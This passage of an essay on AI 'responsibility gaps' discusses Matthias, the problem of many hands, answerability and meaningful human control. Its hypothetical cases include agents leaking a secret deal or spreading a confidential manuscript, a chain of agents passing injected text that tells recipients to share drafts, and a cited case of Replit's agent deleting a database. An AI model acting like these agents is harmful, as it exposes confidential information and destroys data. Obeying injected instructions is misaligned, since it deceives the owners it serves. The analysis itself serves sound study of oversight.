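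The rule for handing control back to the user is still worth copying. The user becomes responsible for the driving again only after the car has issued a clear demand to take over and allowed enough time to respond. Under a similar rule, the junior analyst who had less than a minute for each of the reporting agent's emails, and couldn't see which files it had opened, would have a good defence.

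## Is anyone morally responsible for a decision that no person made?

The law can make a company pay for harm without finding anyone at fault, but that doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. Somebody probably does in the case of the leaked report, because people at the company gave one agent access to both the deal file and outside email, and others had a chance to notice.

Blame is harder to assign when a company was careful and unlucky. Suppose that, having learned from the leak, the company labels its files, blocks outside email once the agent has opened a restricted file, tests the agent with planted instructions, and gives the agent's owner time to read alarms and the power to act on them. The agent then prepares a report for a consultant who is entitled to it. From a law firm's invoice and a director's travel bookings, neither of them confidential, the agent infers which business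 the company is about to buy, and it names that business in a footnote. The deal leaks. Nobody asked for the footnote, no rule covered it, and nobody at the company had heard of an agent doing this.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
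2. The operator of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control a particular act.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for that act.
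5. The machine isn't morally responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias mostly takes the machine's lack of responsibility for granted and concentrates on the people. One example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but the proof doesn't cover any particular ride. The lift also has to try things out to learn, so the manufacturer can't eliminate its mistakes without stopping the learning.

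Agents built on language models fit this description only partly. The reporting agent's model normally stays the same between updates, although its memory may change. Its owners still can't predict what steps it will take, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. That is true, but complete control is a very high standard, and no employer has it over an employee. The argument works only if these people have too little control to be responsible, which is hard to accept for a company that chose the agent's permissions and could have required approval for every email.

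Matthias also points out that an autonomous agent acts outside its maker's "observation horizon", so the maker may learn of a fault only much later. Monitoring can reveal faults sooner, but it can't always make supervision possible, because some machines act too fast for a person to follow or have information that the person lacks. Others are used because no supervisor is available, such as a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist.

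### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before AI agents were in use. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum raised a similar concern about computing in 1996. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) extends this concern to AI agents and warns that responsibility may become too diffuse to have much effect on anyone.

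Suppose five managers vote unanimously to let the reporting agent email outsiders, when three votes would have been enough. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) formally analyses such cases with a counterfactual test of responsibility, which asks roughly whether a person could have prevented the outcome. By that test, none of the five is responsible, because the proposal would have passed without any one manager's vote. This is a responsibility gap even though no AI took part in the decision. If the rules had required unanimity, each manager could have stopped the proposal, and all five would be responsible. The test seems too narrow for moral blame, though, because a manager who votes for something reckless has done wrong whether or not the vote was decisive.

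*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI comes down to either the problem of many hands or the responsibility of groups such as companies. This is hard to disprove in practice, because even a hobbyist who runs an agent alone depends on a model that many people helped to make. But the AI gap can be separated in principle from the problem of many hands. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who designs, builds and operates an autonomous vehicle alone. If she isn't responsible for what it does, the number of people involved can't be the reason. The remedies also differ, since a clear division of duties helps when many people contribute but doesn't make an agent more predictable.

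Both problems occur together when agents trigger other agents. Suppose the reporting agent asks a supplier's agent for prices, and that agent asks a market-data agent, which returns text telling every recipient to share its drafts. Each owner can then pass responsibility along the chain by pointing to the message their agent received. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility is hard to attribute clearly when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

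Linked traces could show where the text entered the chain, but not whether each owner should have let an agent act on a stranger's text. Several owners may be at fault for that, and each one's responsibility needn't shrink as their number grows. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the person who deploys an agent and the provider who built it can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. They don't extend their theory to chains of agents, but this point seems to apply there too.

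### Five kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of several gaps, and distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", where people want to see someone punished but nobody deserves it. The table applies these five gaps to the careful company, except for the public accountability gap, which requires a public body.

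| Gap | What is missing | Example | What a full trace could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody intended or foresaw the footnote | Reveal carelessness, or confirm that there was none |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to one another | The manager can't tell the client how the deal got into the report | Show which records the agent had read, but not for certain why the model used them |
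| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A ministry can't explain a similar leak, because a contractor runs its agent | Supply the facts, if the contractor hands over the trace |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | Each team assumes that another has considered what the agent might infer | Very little unless someone reviews it regularly |
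| Retribution | A deserving target for people's anger | The client wants the company to dismiss someone | Protect innocent staff, but leave the client dissatisfied |

A trace helps most with moral accountability. It could either strengthen or weaken the case that someone is culpable. After the original leak, it would probably reveal a careless decision. At the careful company, it would show that everyone had done what they should, so better evidence would confirm the culpability gap.

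Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that making AI explainable isn't enough to close these gaps, because the explanation may come after the harm and reach only a few specialists. They add that an explanation isn't always necessary, since a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills even if nobody can explain how it chose them.

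### Blame for taking the risk

The commander's case suggests a reply to Matthias. A person decides to deploy an agent, knowing that it may do something unexpected. A driver who speeds through a village can't predict which pedestrian the car will hit, but few people would accept that as an excuse.

Königs describes an engineer who works alone and sends out her vehicle without trying to identify the risks. It injures bystanders. She couldn't predict or control what it did, but she is to blame because she should have taken more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap is plausible only when nobody was careless or malicious. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates such a gap, arguing that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines.

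This reply works well for many real cases. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the operator sitting in it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that others deserved some blame too. Uber had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, and the state's authorities had allowed the tests to attract technology companies.

What the reply implies for the careful company is less clear. If the company took every reasonable precaution and the remaining risk was worth taking, it did nothing wrong and the leak was an accident. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. Even carefully built bridges occasionally collapse, and people can accept this if the builders made the risk as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care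 means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. They add that if the engineers set that standard, they would be judging themselves. The objection also applies to the careful company, because the standard of care for agents is still changing.

It also seems odd to call the leak an accident. If a human assistant had worked out the deal and revealed it to a consultant, most people would blame the assistant. When an AI agent does the same thing, the leak still seems wrong, but there seems to be no one to blame. Johannes Himmelreich defines responsibility gaps by a similar comparison, in which a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Königs replies that a human might also have had a good excuse, depending on details the definition leaves out. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but many assistants would have had no such excuse, so the feeling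 that a responsible person is missing has some basis.

This is not necessarily a reason to avoid agents. Suppose human assistants cause 20 leaks a year, 15 of them through carelessness, while agents doing the same work cause eight, two of them through somebody's carelessness. The share of leaks with nobody to blame rises from 25% to 75%, but most clients would still prefer the agents because there are 12 fewer leaks.

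Königs thinks that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not very worrying. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap matters by definition. This is mostly a point about words, because calling something a gap doesn't prove that anything ought to fill it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a better reason for concern, which is that people who expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome, because when every option does serious harm, leaving the choice to a machine may spare a person a heavy burden.

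### Answering without being to blame

Even if nobody at the careful company deserves blame, its client will expect an explanation. Baum and colleagues argue that somebody owes one. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. It has a sensible reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision. The leader neither ordered nor foresaw this, but she still has to answer to the students, because supervising them is part of her role and she had the chance to protect their interests when she set up the agent.

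Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, a duty to explain that doesn't depend on fault. The leader may be able to justify what happened, perhaps because the meetings she kept were more urgent. Or she may have an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that she couldn't reasonably have noticed. She can be blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, arguing that people answer only for harm that reflects their judgement, and that someone who couldn't have foreseen a harm had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The owner of the careful company's agent had no opportunity to stop this particular footnote, but had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general.

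Making the owner answer for the agent deals with bad luck better than blaming the owner for taking a risk, because the owner has to answer however good the precautions were. But this closes only the gap in accountability. A client who wants to know who wronged it may learn that nobody did. Luck also still matters, because if two companies take the same precautions and only one company's agent leaks a deal, only that company has to explain itself. Baum and colleagues accept this and regard some luck as part of having a role.

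Someone could also choose to take responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether a person can do this just by saying so. The agent's owner might declare in advance, "If this agent leaks anything, I will answer for it." Another possibility is vicarious responsibility, where one person answers for what somebody else did. A parent who did nothing wrong may still apologise to a neighbour for a window their child broke. Trystan Goetze's *Mind the gap* (2022) applies a similar idea, called "moral entanglement", to autonomous systems.

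Neither approach requires fault, so both can cover the careful company. They give somebody a reason to apologise and make amends without making that person guilty. The declaration must also be voluntary. If a company makes a junior analyst sign one to keep their job, it has created a moral crumple zone.

### Meaningful human control

It would be better to design systems so that fewer gaps arise. That is the aim of "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a version in 2018 with two conditions:

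- Tracking: the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons were different, it would behave differently.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and can't do, and is also aware of their own responsibility for it and able to act on it.

The careful company could test for tracking by giving the agent two versions of the same records, one in which the deal is secret and one in which newspapers have already announced it. If the footnote appears in both reports, the agent isn't responding to the need for confidentiality.

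An agent can also respond well to immediate reasons and badly to broader ones. In another example from Baum and colleagues, the research leader's agent forwards an unpublished manuscript about six times. It has a good immediate reason each time, but together the emails spread confidential work more widely than she would have allowed.

A company fails the tracing condition if no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility it requires. For example, the engineers may know that the agent can infer secrets but regard confidentiality as the sales division's concern, while the head of sales may care a great deal about confidentiality but not know the agent can do this. Storing a trace doesn't satisfy the condition, despite the similar name. An investigator might follow the trace to the head of sales and find that she didn't understand the agent.

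Monitoring can contribute to both conditions. A check that blocks any email about an unannounced deal makes the whole system respond to confidentiality, even if the model doesn't. An alarm raised after the email is sent only shows that tracking has failed. The head of sales can learn from traces what the agent tends to do, but this doesn't give her the authority to change it.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down the agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should respect and the conditions for consulting a human. That person then inspects what the agent did and revises the document. This seems sensible, and regular inspection should catch patterns like the neglect of the students. But a new kind of leak can still happen before anyone has thought of a rule against it, as it did at the careful company. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that organisations could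 produce the documents and carry out the inspections just to satisfy regulators, without changing anything in practice.

### Could the agent itself be responsible?

Matthias's argument would also fail if the machine were responsible, and there are some reasons to think that an AI agent could be. A language model can weigh reasons, explain a choice and change its behavior after criticism, which is much of what people expect from a responsible adult. People also blame companies, which have no feelings of their own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises the case of an agent that causes harm and has no identifiable owner. Its victims would have nobody else to turn to, which gives society a practical reason to treat the agent as some kind of person.

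Many philosophers nevertheless start from the assumption that only humans can be responsible agents, as Coeckelbergh (2019) does in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. One reason for this assumption is that blame seems to require someone who can care about having done wrong. Replit's agent produced a dramatic confession after it deleted Lemkin's database, but the confession is poor evidence that the agent cared.

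It is also unclear what people would be blaming. The reporting agent is a model combined with a prompt and some tools. The company may run 50 copies at once and replace the model next month. Companies usually keep their names, their assets and many of their managers long enough to answer for what they did.

The practical objection to holding the agent responsible is that people would use its responsibility to escape their own. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), an essay by a bioethicist, warns that even limited legal personhood for AI would create a dangerous "escape hatch". Blaming the agent needn't excuse anyone, since several parties can be fully responsible at once, but a company would still find it very convenient to blame an agent that can't take legal action against it.

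The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the argument that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. The premise still looks right for today's agents, but companies have largely ignored the conclusion. When an agent causes harm, they can still correct it by retraining it or removing a tool. This makes sense whatever the agent's moral status, because correcting it doesn't require blaming it.

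### Ignorance and the duty to look

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful here because observability mainly gives people knowledge rather than control, and this knowledge weakens the excuse that they couldn't have known.

Suppose the careful company's traces show that for months the agent had been inferring secrets in one run out of 200. Until the leak, the results had appeared only in internal reports. Without the traces, the owner could truthfully say that nobody could have known, but now the client can ask why the owner didn't look at them, and the company may seem less careful than it did before.

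Nobody can read everything, so the duty to look has limits. An owner who read 100 of these runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 39% chance of seeing the problem, and reading 600 would have raised that to about 95%. An owner who read 100 and missed the problem has a decent excuse, unlike one who read none. The duty also depends on how serious the harm could be and how easily a search could find the problem. A programmer might need only an afternoon to write a search that checks every report for the names of businesses in secret negotiations.

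A company could try to stay ignorant by keeping no traces of what its agents do. But somebody would have to make that decision, and if they made it to avoid finding out, they would be to blame for the ignorance.

A person can know what an agent is doing without being able to control it. An analyst who notices the pattern in May but has no power to restrict or stop the agent should tell someone who does, and isn't to blame if that person does nothing. A manager who receives the warning and lets the agent continue unchanged can't blame a leak in June on bad luck.
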